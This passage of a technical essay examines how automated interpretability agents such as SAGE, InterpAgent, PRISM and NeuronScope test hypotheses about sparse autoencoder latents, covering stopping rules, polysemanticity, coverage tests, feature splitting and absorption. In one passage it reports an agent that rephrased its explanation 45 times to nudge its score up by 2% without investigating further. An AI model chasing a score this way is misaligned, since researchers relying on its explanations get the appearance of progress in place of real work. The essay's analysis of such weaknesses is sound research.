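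Conventional significance tests violate the likelihood principle. In an example from Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 94% of cancer patients survive three months on the usual treatment, and researchers want to know whether a new one does better. One trial treats 100 patients. Another treats patients until two have died. Suppose that in both trials the second death is patient 100. If the survival rate is $s$, the probability of the observed sequence of outcomes is $s^{98}(1-s)^2$ in either trial. But the p-value is about 0.057 in the first trial and below 0.02 in the second, so only the second is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-values differ because they also include the probability of results that could have happened but did not, and those results depend on the trial's design.

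Many statisticians see this as a fault in the likelihood principle, not in p-values. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) describes two investigators with the same data from 200 patients. One planned to stop there and can claim a significant result, but the other planned to continue to 400, with an early look at 200, and cannot. Looking twice raises the probability of a false positive. Allan Birnbaum, who derived the likelihood principle from two widely accepted principles in 1962, later rejected it partly because it does not limit how often an investigator is misled.

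The two sides are largely answering different questions about search paths. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence that one complete path provides about one latent. It does not give the share of latents for which SAGE's final description is wrong. Estimating that share requires knowing how SAGE chooses its tests and when it stops.

A more troubling objection is that every candidate hypothesis may be wrong. In active learning, a machine learning algorithm chooses which examples to label. David MacKay noted in 1992 that this produces an unrepresentative sample, but dismissed the problem by appeal to the likelihood principle. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) replies that this defence assumes a well-specified model, meaning that one of the candidates is true. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) adds that how the data were gathered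 does seem to matter for the conclusion in some situations. According to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), selective sampling and wrong models are closely connected problems that people often discuss separately.

Explainers are vulnerable here because a short English phrase is seldom exactly right. SAGE's description of the "lock" latent includes Python's "Event", which coordinates parts of a program but is not a lock. Suppose a latent fires on code locks and padlocks but not on door locks. An explainer that tests several door locks will favour "code locks only", and one that tests several padlocks will favour "all locks". Each would have a large likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong answer. The choice of tests still cancels from the formula, but it determines which wrong candidate the ratio favours.

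### When the cancellation fails

The derivation requires that the explainer know nothing about the unit beyond what is in the log. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) makes the same assumption explicit: knowing which test the experimenter has chosen, before the result is in, should not change anyone's beliefs about the unknown quantity. SAGE's log of evidence breaks this assumption. The explainer begins by reading the ten texts that activate the latent most strongly, but the log starts with the first test. If $s$ stands for the missing examples, the probability of the log becomes

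$$P(\text{log} \mid \theta) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta)\right] \sum_s P(s \mid \theta) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(q_t \mid h_{t-1}, s).$$

The sum on the right depends on $\theta$, because a different kind of latent would have had different top examples. It therefore does not cancel, and the explainer's choices become evidence about $\theta$. For example, if its first hypothesis mentions Java, the ten texts probably included Java code. The remedy is to add the examples to the log. Because they are the strongest ten from a large body of text, their likelihood must account for that selection rather than treat them as ten ordinary tests.

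Information can enter in other ways. InterpAgent may start from an existing label, which somebody wrote after seeing activations that are not in the agent's log. An explainer may also know from its training how the latents of a popular model tend to behave, or have memorised published findings about the latent it is studying. Tan and colleagues disabled network access and hid both the reference latents and the evaluation texts from their agents. This prevents an agent from looking up the answer during the search, but it cannot remove what the agent learned in training. The decision to stop can also carry information. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) uses the term "informative" for stopping rules that affect what a Bayesian should infer. A researcher would be following an informative rule if they cancelled a search after seeing a confusing page of activations elsewhere.

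The log must also include every test. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You*, Essick and Farah (2026) study a similar problem in astronomy. They simulated a search for stars with unseen companions, in which astronomers chose the 100 most promising of 1,396 candidates for closer observation. Stars with companions made up 74% of the chosen objects, 21% of all the candidates and 7.4% of the underlying population. An analysis that used all the data, without modeling how the astronomers chose, estimated the population share at 3.9%, with a 90% range of 1.5% to 9.3% that includes the true 7.4%. By the same logic, the share of an explainer's tests that activate a latent is not an estimate of how often the latent fires in ordinary text, but an analysis of the full log can still be sound.

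This works only if the analysis includes all the data on which the choices depended. Essick and Farah also show that discarding follow-up observations because of their results breaks the cancellation, since the probability of discarding one then depends on the unknown quantity. Discarding them for reasons known beforehand does no harm. An explainer can safely drop a test text because it duplicates an earlier one, but not because the latent failed to activate on it. A log of the "lock" search that kept only the activating texts would omit the one informative test, leaving three pieces of code and a ratio of 1. Published results often have gaps of this kind. DAFI, for example, reports only its best round, which can also inflate the score.

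Finally, the likelihoods must allow for tests that resemble each other. Simply multiplying them assumes that each result is independent of the earlier ones once $\theta$ and the test are known, as *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) states. Suppose SAGE followed its door sentence with "She turned the lock on the gate", and the latent again did not fire. Treating the two results as independent would mean multiplying 4.75 by itself, which gives about 22.6. But if an all-locks latent missed the door because a latent for household locks fired instead, it would probably miss the gate too. After the first miss, the probability of a second might be 0.99 under the narrow reading and 0.8 under the broad one. The second result would then multiply 4.75 by only about 1.24, giving a total of about 5.9.

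We can account for this by replacing $p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta)$ with $p(a_t \mid q_t, \theta, h_{t-1})$, as Hedman does, and the explainer's choices still cancel. But the new probabilities are hard to estimate. InterpAgent writes 24 prompts for a hypothesis, half of them controls. Because one language model generates them all to test one idea, they are probably closer to a handful of independent tests than to 24.

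### Uses of an incomplete path

Verdicts become useful when the raw activations are lost. Suppose a reader knows only that SAGE tried the door sentence and that its analyser reported no activation. If the analyser reports correctly 90% of the time, it would report no activation with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ for a code-lock latent and $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ for an all-locks latent. The ratio is 3.3, down from 4.75 for the measurement itself. The verdict is weaker evidence than the measurement, and it gets weaker the more often the explainer misreads its results.

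A reader can also use the path to list the kinds of input that nobody tried. These gaps matter because an explainer's own tests can miss large failures. After the agents had submitted their latents for Portuguese, Tan and colleagues measured those latents on eight new Portuguese sentences and twelve contrasting texts. The latents that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna had chosen did not fire on an ordinary Portuguese sentence about rain, but did fire on an English warranty statement. A reader who finds no warranties among the explainer's test texts, or no text outside the original subject, can test those inputs next.

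The early hypotheses also hint at what the explainer inferred from examples missing from the log. If one of SAGE's first hypotheses concerns an unexpected subject, that subject probably appeared in the top-activating texts, though the hypothesis may be a stray guess. If the texts are still on Neuronpedia, reading them is more reliable than reconstructing them from the hypotheses.

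## Several accepted hypotheses as a sign of polysemanticity

Some searches end with more than one accepted hypothesis. The unit may be polysemantic, and SAGE and InterpAgent each have a rule for drawing that conclusion. The hypotheses may also describe parts of one broad feature, or the tests may have been too weak to eliminate any of them.

### Two published rules

According to Han and colleagues, SAGE identifies a latent as polysemantic when it accepts several hypotheses that do not overlap. The reviewer model then separately describes each pattern and the conditions under which it activates the latent. For a monosemantic latent, the reviewer typically writes a single description.

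But two hypotheses can cover entirely different texts and still describe one feature. The "lock" latent fired on Python, C++ and Java code. If SAGE had started with a separate hypothesis for each language, it could have accepted all three, and the hypotheses would not overlap. The latent would still respond to one thing, locks in code. Similarly, a separate hypothesis for each contraction would pass for EleutherAI's latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". SAGE is prompted to make narrow claims, which makes such cases more likely.

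A concept can also consist of several aspects. *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features* gives the example of Einstein, which could be broken down into "German", "physics", "relativity" and "famous". The post tested latents for such components and found that many decompose intuitively, but many others do not. An explainer that accepted "physics" and "German" as separate hypotheses for an Einstein latent would record two distinct meanings for a single feature.

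InterpAgent, by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, applies more conditions before flagging a latent as polysemantic. It first keeps the hypotheses that meet a threshold for average rank and a minimum coherence rating, which is the language model's score for how well they fit the top examples. A judge model then rates how different the remaining hypotheses are in meaning. The agent flags the latent if at least two distinct hypotheses pass and neither dominates the other across the seven metrics.

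The check for distinct meanings usefully removes paraphrases, but the other conditions are weaker than they look. Ranks are relative. With five hypotheses, the average ranks always have a mean of 3, whether the hypotheses are all excellent or all useless, so a good rank shows only that the others did worse. Dominance is also rare between evenly matched hypotheses. If each of the seven metrics independently had an equal chance of favouring either one, the probability that one would dominate the other is

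$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{64}.$$

Real metrics are correlated, so one hypothesis dominates another more often than it would if they were independent, but two equally mediocre hypotheses will still usually pass. The minimum coherence rating is therefore the only absolute standard of support, and it measures a language model's reading of the examples rather than how the latent responds to new tests.

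### A French latent and a disputed one

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando illustrate the rule with two latents in Gemma 2 2B. For the first, the layer 0 latent, all four revisions settled on informal French, and the agent classified it as monosemantic. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent descriptions would be, because the later revisions built on the earlier ones. All four also kept the subject of technology from the original label, so they may all fail to describe how the latent responds to French text on other subjects.

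For latent 12773 in layer 4, the hypotheses did not converge:

| Hypothesis | Source | Average rank | Coherence rating | p-value | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and equations | Search for latents by subject | 2.29 | 0.60 | < 0.001 | 13.07 |
| Terms from medical research | One-shot label | 2.57 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.99 |
| Pharmacology and geometry, especially compound terms | First revision | 3.36 | 0.70 | < 0.001 | 8.54 |
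| The same, with some Spanish word forms | Second revision | 3.71 | 0.40 | 0.038 | 1.22 |
| Scientific text with similar terms and word forms | Fourth revision | 3.79 | 0.80 | 0.182 | 0.55 |
| Scientific text, with a focus on noun–adjective agreement | Third revision | 5.29 | 0.30 | 0.088 | 0.86 |

The agent flagged this latent as polysemantic because code and equations remained competitive with medical and technical language. The top two hypotheses tied on detection, fuzzing and similarity of meaning. Neither dominated the other, since the medical hypothesis did better on the two metrics for which a language model rates how well texts fit the hypothesis's wording, while the code hypothesis did much better on the two that use the latent's measured activations.

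The tied scores don't help much either. Both hypotheses had perfect detection scores, but so did the third revision for the French latent, whose prompts activated the latent less than the controls did. The one-shot label for that latent scored 0.89 on detection with a Cohen's $d$ of zero. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define both metrics as comparing texts that activate the latent with texts that do not, but $d$ could not be negative if the texts were grouped that way. The agent may instead have grouped them by what the hypothesis predicted. If so, the judge only had to recognise prompts that a language model had written from the same hypothesis, which it could do even if the latent did not respond.

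Latent 12773 might respond to a single broad feature, such as dense technical terminology, rather than being polysemantic. All six hypotheses describe some kind of technical writing. The medical prompts activated the latent more than their controls did on average, but far less consistently than the code prompts did. This would make sense if the latent responded to something that only some medical text contains. The first revision, which mentions compound terms, separated its prompts from its controls much better than the medical label did.

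Another possibility is that the medical hypothesis is poor and was accepted because of its wording. Its p-value of 0.064 is above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the test was small. An effect of 0.99 with that p-value suggests about six texts on each side. With twelve, the same effect would give a p-value below 0.02. The test therefore cannot settle whether medical text activates the latent.

Some evidence suggests that the latent is polysemantic, with one feature for medicine and another for code. The one-shot label came from top-activating examples, so some of those examples were probably about medicine. The code hypothesis came from the search for latents by subject, which uses its own prompts. Two ways of sampling the latent's behaviour therefore led to two subjects, but a single broad technical feature could produce the same result.

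Hypotheses can also tie because they are all poor. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that when no revision beats the one-shot label, the latent is typically poorly defined or polysemantic, so every hypothesis performs about equally well. But a polysemantic latent should have at least two good hypotheses, while a poorly defined one has none. The explainer also affects how often the one-shot label stays on top. In layer 17, this happened for 34% of 100 latents with GPT-4o mini, 20.5% of 200 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16.7% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of GPT-4o mini's ties probably occurred because it could not think of a better hypothesis.

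An agent may also suspect that a latent has several meanings when it has missed a single abstract one. In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent that labelled a latent polysemantic and tested four theories over five rounds. Without investigating further, it then rephrased its explanation 45 times, which raised its score by 2%. A human researcher described the same latent with one pattern, grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. That explanation was accurate in manual tests, though it scored below chance on detection and fuzzing.

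### What precise hypotheses can miss

As with the "amnesty" latent, a search can miss a second feature even if every test succeeds. Suppose the polysemantic neuron from *Towards Monosemanticity* fired only on Korean text and academic citations. An explainer testing the hypothesis "Korean text" writes 12 Korean sentences, which all activate the neuron, and 12 controls in Japanese and Chinese, which do not. Another explainer starts with "academic citations", uses book reviews and lists of names as controls, and also gets perfect results. Each would conclude that the neuron is monosemantic.

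Let $F$ be the set of texts on which the unit fires and $H$ the set of texts that fit a hypothesis. Two different fractions describe how well they match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap H|}{|F|}.$$

A hypothesis's precision is the share of its matching texts that activate the unit. Its coverage, usually called recall, is the share of activating texts that match it. If a unit activates on every Korean text and every text with citations, and 60% of the activating texts are Korean and 40% contain citations, both hypotheses have a precision of 1, but their coverage is 0.6 and 0.4.

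Sentences that an explainer writes from its hypothesis all come from $H$, so they can measure only precision. To measure coverage, the explainer needs a sample from $F$, which it can get by running ordinary text through the model and keeping the passages that activate the unit. Controls seldom reveal what the hypothesis misses, since random text rarely contains a citation and the explainer chooses near misses that resemble Korean.

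SAGE would do better if its first hypotheses happened to include both subjects, because it could accept both. But the successful tests would not show that the list was complete. The real neuron also fires on English dialogue and web requests, and an explainer could verify the first two meanings without finding the others.

A less complete explanation can even score higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne's human experts wrote that one latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation had a detection score of 59%, while an automatic explanation that mentioned only "so far" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the judge model has trouble applying detailed explanations, so a low score need not mean that the extra patterns are wrong. The example also shows why the number of patterns in an explanation can differ from the number of features. All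 three phrases mean "up to now", so a latent that fires on them may well be monosemantic.

### A test based on coverage

A stronger test for polysemanticity would require each hypothesis to be precise and the hypotheses together to cover the texts that activate the unit, across the whole range of activation. Each hypothesis should also explain texts that the others do not. Finally, the unit should not activate on inputs that belong to the most plausible broader concept but fit none of the hypotheses. The table compares the expected results for two hypotheses, A and B.

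| What the unit responds to | Are A and B precise? | Do they cover the activating texts? | What happens in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated features, A and B | Yes | Only together | Silent |
| One broad feature that includes A and B | Yes | No, other cases of it remain | Fires |
| One feature that A and B word differently | Yes | Each does so alone | Nothing lies in between |
| Three unrelated features, A, B and C | Yes | No, texts with C remain | Silent |
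| Something that neither A nor B describes | No | No | Unpredictable |

The precision column is the same in the first four rows, which are the cases an explainer needs to tell apart. SAGE's successful tests measure only precision.

Checking coverage takes a moderate amount of data. If the hypotheses fail to explain a share $u$ of the activating texts, the probability that a random sample of $n$ activating texts contains none of the unexplained ones is $(1-u)^n$. When $u$ is 5%, this probability is about 60% for a sample of ten and just under 5% for a sample of 59. SAGE's ten starting texts are even less suitable for this check than ten random ones, because they are the texts with the strongest activations.

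To cover the whole range, a researcher could divide the activations into ten bands by strength and draw 59 texts from each. A judge model would then have to compare 590 texts with the hypotheses. The lower bands matter because, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found, the top activations often look clean while the lower ones, over 98% of the total, look different and much noisier.

The noise makes complete coverage unrealistic, and requiring it would leave many latents unclassified. A more useful test is how much the second hypothesis adds in each band. It is good evidence for a second feature if it explains a third of the texts in most bands, but not if it explains only a few of the weakest activations, among many that fit no pattern.

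Testing the inputs in between requires some imagination. The "amnesty" latent also fires on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The four words have unrelated meanings, but the last three contain the letters "mst", and "amnesty" has an "m" followed closely by "st". The latent may therefore be responding to a spelling pattern, which an explainer could test with "gemstone" and "Amsterdam". If the latent fired on both, the apparent second meaning would probably be part of the same pattern. For latent 12773, similar tests would use legal contracts or engineering manuals without code, equations or medical terms.

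Someone still has to decide when several properties count as one. *SAEVerbalizer (2026)*, which assesses whether a latent is monosemantic from its activating examples, instructs its judge to accept a comma-separated explanation only if the terms describe "one unified local property". It also warns against vague explanations such as "important words". This standard is sensible because almost any two subjects fit under a vague enough heading. Unlike "important words", which predicts almost nothing, "technical text" is specific enough to make predictions about contracts and manuals.

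A latent that does not fire on inputs between the accepted hypotheses may still represent a single feature. For example, a latent for technical text might not fire on engineering manuals because a more specific latent has absorbed them. A latent can also respond to an apparent mixture of inputs but have a single effect on the output. About 15% of the latents that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were better described by the next token they help predict. One of them helps predict words related to applications, so its inputs could cover many subjects and pass every part of the coverage test. Ruling out a single effect requires changing the activation and observing the output, as DAFI does.

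### Counting meanings by clustering

Clustering is a way to look for several meanings without relying on the order in which an explainer generates them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) groups the texts that activate a unit before any language model describes them. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, spread evenly across that range. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The k-means algorithm then divides the excerpts into five groups by similarity, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a label for each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

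PRISM measures polysemanticity by how similar the labels are. If $e_i$ is the numerical representation of label $i$ and $k$ is the number of groups, the score is the average over all pairs:

$$s = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A low value means the labels are diverse, which Kopf and colleagues take as a sign of polysemanticity. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic received labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

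Kopf and colleagues tested the labels on about 60 units in each of four models. For each label, they had Gemini write ten texts and compared the unit's activations on these with those on 1,000 control texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text written from the label activates the unit more strongly than a control does, so chance is 0.5. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's one-shot explanations.

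This comparison favours PRISM because it gets five attempts and keeps the best. The average over all five labels was 0.65, almost the same as the one-shot score. The randomisation checks give a fairer baseline. The best of five still reached 0.65 when Kopf and colleagues gave neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, and 0.68 when they had Gemini label groups of unrelated sentences. The real labels are therefore clearly better than random ones, but picking the best of five is enough on its own to match the one-shot method.

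The advantage largely disappears for SAE latents. The best PRISM label had an AUC of 0.57 for latents in GPT-2 Small, the same as a competing method that also considers a latent's effect on the output. For latents in Gemma 2, the best PRISM label scored 0.54 and the competing method scored 0.58.

In a randomisation check of the similarity score, five labels drawn at random from different units were usually much less similar than the five labels for one unit. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with similarities often close to the random baseline. The average label for a Llama neuron had an AUC of 0.52, so the labels hardly predicted activation at all. Their diversity could mean that the neurons are extremely polysemantic, or the labels may simply be bad, just as several tied hypotheses may all be poor. The Gemma 2 latents had the most similar labels, which suggests monosemanticity, but their average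 AUC was only 0.43, so labels can agree with each other and still be wrong about the unit.

Fixing the number of groups at five also affects the result, because the score depends on how k-means divides the excerpts. Similar groups should receive similar labels, so PRISM does not report five meanings for every unit. But suppose that two labels for the same feature have a similarity of 0.9 and two labels for different features have a similarity of 0.3. A unit with two features scores 0.54 if three groups go to one feature and two to the other, but 0.66 if the division is four to one. The four-to-one division makes the unit look less polysemantic, although it has two features in both cases. If a unit had eight features, some of them would have to share a group. Kopf and colleagues leave the effect of changing the number of groups to future work.

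The groups may also follow the subject of the text instead of what activates the unit. The encoder represents each 512-token excerpt as a whole, while the unit may fire on a single word. A neuron that responds to units of time could therefore have separate groups for sport, cooking and history. Gemini receives the excerpts with the activating tokens highlighted, which should help it identify what the groups share. In one such case, it mentioned units of time for almost every group. A co-author who labelled six units by hand found much the same patterns as Gemini, which tended to add more context. The co-author's ratings of polysemanticity correlated highly with PRISM's scores, but six units judged by one person is a very small test.

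*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) combines clustering with an iterative search. The system writes several broad explanations of a neuron from its top-activating texts and splits these explanations into single conditions. It then groups conditions with similar wording and picks a representative from each group. An agent then runs the search for up to five rounds, each time proposing eight new versions of each representative and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

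This refinement raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, but it cannot change the number of meanings counted. The groups are fixed before the agent receives any feedback on its explanations, so it never merges two groups with the same meaning or splits a group that contains two features. NeuronScope counts about 5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.4 in both Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers, and those neurons may not be typical of the rest.

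The examples suggest the counts are too high for some neurons. One Llama neuron received three meanings: the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These meanings are nested, since Rolla is a town with a university. An older method described the neuron as responding to certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often in connection with a university. This single description may be more accurate than three separate meanings.

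Another neuron received six meanings, all related to programming. Two of them concern the start of a comment, and a third also mentions the "#" symbol that begins comments in Python. One of the three original explanations, about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", matches none of the final six. The grouping step seems to have counted one pattern more than once and dropped another. A coverage test could catch both mistakes, because the duplicates would explain the same activating texts, and any activating texts about calculation would remain unexplained.

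A search can also allow for several meanings within one explanation. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replace the usual free-form sentence with a structured list of components, which they revise through a tree-based search. They test explanations against near misses chosen for their similarity to the activating sentences, and these tests revealed biases in existing methods. Both the component format and the tree search improved the explanations. They also used their approach to study how the complexity and polysemanticity of latents change across layers. PRISM's scores show no consistent trend with depth in the four models that Kopf and colleagues examined.

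## Repeated narrowing as a sign of feature splitting or absorption

An explainer often starts with a natural category and finds that the unit does not fire on some of the category's most obvious members. It then narrows the hypothesis and tests again, or keeps the category and adds an exception. This pattern could come from feature splitting, which makes latents narrower, or from absorption, which leaves gaps in general latents.

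Narrowing is common in SAGE's results. Han and colleagues compare SAGE's descriptions of four latents with one-shot labels in detail, and three of SAGE's descriptions are much narrower. A label about land-based habitats, animals and planets became the word "terrestrial", and one about Java exceptions became the string "IllegalArgument". One-shot labels tend to be too broad, and SAGE is prompted to make specific claims, so some narrowing is likely for any latent. The description of the "amnesty" latent instead includes exceptions. The latent fires on "hamstring" but not on "hamster" or "Amsterdam", so the letters "mst" are not enough to activate it.

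### Three explanations for the "can't" latent

The clearest example of narrowing is the "can't" latent from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. Its one-shot label covered all negative contractions with "n't", but the latent did not fire on "won't" or "don't". According to the final description, it fires on the token "'t" when that token follows "can". "Won't" and "don't" also end in "'t", so the latent must depend on what comes before those characters.

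The latent may be a product of splitting. In that case, a smaller dictionary would have one latent for all negative contractions, while this one has separate latents for "can't", "won't" and "don't".

Absorption could have happened in two ways. The "can't" latent could be a general latent for contractions that fails to fire on "won't" and "don't" because latents for those words fire instead. This is less likely, since SAGE's description includes no contraction other than "can't". The "can't" latent could also have done the absorbing, in which case another latent in the dictionary would fire on contractions in general but fail to fire on "can't".

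Finally, the latent may be narrow with nothing missing from it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the set of inputs that activate a latent as a concept in its own right, which need not match any human category. "Negative contractions" is a category from grammar, and the model may treat "can't" separately.

The search path is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because they depend on other latents and SAGE measures only one. An absorbing latent is especially hard to recognise from its own path. An explainer testing the "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues found would get activations on "short" and "SHORT" and reasonably describe it as a detector for that word. The tests would not reveal that the latent's direction also includes "starts with S".

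Chanin and colleagues also showed that a latent can become narrower while the feature it represents stays the same. They trained a small SAE on synthetic data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. They then made a rare feature occur only together with a common one, and the latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present. An explainer studying that latent would have to add an exception to its hypothesis, although the common feature was as broad as before.

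The dictionary's sparsity also matters. Among the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, those with few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high precision but low coverage, while those with many active latents tended to have first-letter latents with low precision but high coverage. An explainer could therefore narrow its hypothesis repeatedly with one SAE but not with another trained on the same layer of the same model.

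A zero in the log can also mean that a latent nearly fired. In a top-k SAE, a latent may have a positive score on "won't" but not fire because other latents scored higher, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. A JumpReLU latent outputs zero whenever its score is below its threshold. Recording the score before the cutoff would distinguish a latent that nearly fired from one that did not respond at all.

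### Running the rejected inputs through the whole dictionary

The missing measurements would take little compute, because the encoder can compute every latent's activation in one pass. A researcher could take SAGE's test texts, including the ones that failed, and add other contractions such as "isn't" and "couldn't". Near misses such as "cannot" and "it's" would help distinguish a latent for negative contractions from one for negation or apostrophes. The researcher would then list every latent that fires on the final token of each word.

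Next, the researcher would find out which of these latents represent what the contractions have in common. This requires a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a category from the language model's activations. A probe for negative contractions gives a direction in activation space, which the researcher can compare with the latents' decoder directions. Finally, the researcher would run the same texts through a smaller dictionary for the same layer and look for a single latent that fires on all of them.

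This procedure needs a small adjustment for the "can't" latent because that latent belongs to a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of a block of neurons from the block's input. The probe should therefore use the block's output, where the decoder directions are, and the smaller dictionary should be another transcoder for the same block.

Han and colleagues did not make these measurements, so the outcomes in the table are hypothetical.

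| Explanation | Latents that fire in the full dictionary | Does the "can't" latent supply the shared direction? | Smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A separate latent for each word, and none for all three | Yes, as do the other two latents for their own words | One latent fires on all three words |
| The "can't" latent absorbed part of a general one | A general latent fires on "won't" and "don't" but not on "can't" | Yes | One latent probably fires on all three |
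| The "can't" latent is general, with gaps | It also fires on words such as "isn't", while separate latents fire on "won't" and "don't" | Yes, and the separate latents supply it for their words | One latent probably fires on all three |
| The "can't" latent is simply narrow | A general latent fires on all three, or no latent groups them | No, or hardly at all | The same general latent, or none |

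Not finding a broad latent in the smaller dictionary would be weak evidence against splitting, because that dictionary may be too small to include any latent for contractions.

How much a latent contributes along the shared direction depends on its activation as well as its alignment with the probe. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on the word "short" it activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this small component matters. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

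### Why one similarity score is not enough

A researcher might hope to shorten this check by measuring how similar the "can't" latent is to a broad latent in the smaller dictionary. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activation can disagree completely. Two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion with perpendicular directions. If $u$ and $v$ are the activations of two latents on the same token, and a bar stands for the average over all tokens, their activation similarity is

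$$\rho = \frac{\overline{uv}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2}\;\overline{v^2}}}.$$

In their idealised model of splitting, several narrow latents with the same direction replace a broad one, and each fires on its own part of the inputs. If a narrow latent takes over a share $p$ of the broad latent's energy (its average squared activation), the similarity between the two is $\sqrt{p}$. Suppose "can't" accounts for 16% of the energy of a latent for negative contractions and "don't" for 36%. The narrow latents for these words would then have similarities of 0.4 and 0.6 to the broad one, even though the split is perfect.

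The same formula applies to the other explanations if, wherever the "can't" latent fires, its activation is proportional to the broad latent's. The table shows how similar the larger dictionary's latents would be to the broad latent in the smaller one.

| Larger dictionary | "can't" latent | Most similar other latent |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 0.40 | 0.60, for "don't" |
| Absorption by the "can't" latent | 0.40 | 0.92, for a general latent with a gap at "can't" |
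| A narrow latent beside an intact general one | 0.40 | 1.00, for the general latent |

The "can't" latent scores 0.4 in every case, so only the other latents can distinguish the explanations. The absorbed latent's score of 0.92 is also high enough to be mistaken for a match between two imperfectly trained dictionaries. Checking each word separately would reveal the gap more reliably than averaging over all contractions.

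Suvorikova and colleagues propose comparing all the latents at once. Their method matches one dictionary's energy to the other's with the smallest total penalty, where matching less similar latents carries a larger penalty. In the idealised case of absorption, the share of the general latent's energy matched to the absorbing latent equals the share absorbed. This share is harder to interpret in a full dictionary, where thousands of latents compete for the same matches.

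### Measuring splitting and absorption directly

Most studies measure splitting and absorption with a task from Chanin and colleagues that is based on the first letters of words. The researcher shows the language model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and records the activations at that word. The researcher then trains a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tests it on the rest.

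To detect splitting, they use sparse probes, which may look at only $k$ latents. The score is F1, which combines precision with coverage:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

Under one test, an additional latent counts as part of a split if allowing it raises F1 by more than 0.03. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and using both worked much better than using either alone. For the letter "N", a second latent made little difference. The 0.03 threshold was chosen after looking at such cases, where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

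The same measure would work for contractions. Suppose the "can't" latent fires on 20% of negative contractions and on nothing else, giving an F1 of 0.33. Adding a "don't" latent that covers another 40% would raise it to 0.75, far above the threshold. But this would also happen if the model had always represented the two words separately, because the researcher chooses the category. Finding one broad latent in a smaller dictionary would be better evidence of splitting. Even an accurate probe for the whole category would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

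To measure absorption, the researchers start with words on which no latent for the letter fires, although the linear probe still identifies the letter. They then estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer. They count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly classifies as starting with that letter. The rate rises as SAEs become larger or sparser.

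These strict conditions probably make the rate an underestimate, because they exclude cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word's activations has little effect. A similar problem could affect tests of the "can't" latent in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, depending on where that model uses the information.

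### When a broader latent is really a parent

The whole-dictionary check relies on finding a general latent that fires on "can't", "won't" and "don't". Researchers often define a parent latent similarly, as one that fires whenever its child does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) call this condition activation coverage and show in *Tree SAE* that it is not enough to identify a parent.

One latent fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no discernible meaning. Because it fired so often, many unrelated latents appeared to be its children. Another latent responded to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". Two of its apparent children covered more specific expressions of time, but a third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The third appeared to be a child because the time latent was weakly active on those words, and any activation above zero counted as firing.

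To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a condition about directions. They train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires and use its direction, $d^*$, as the direction of the child's concept. If $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, the score is

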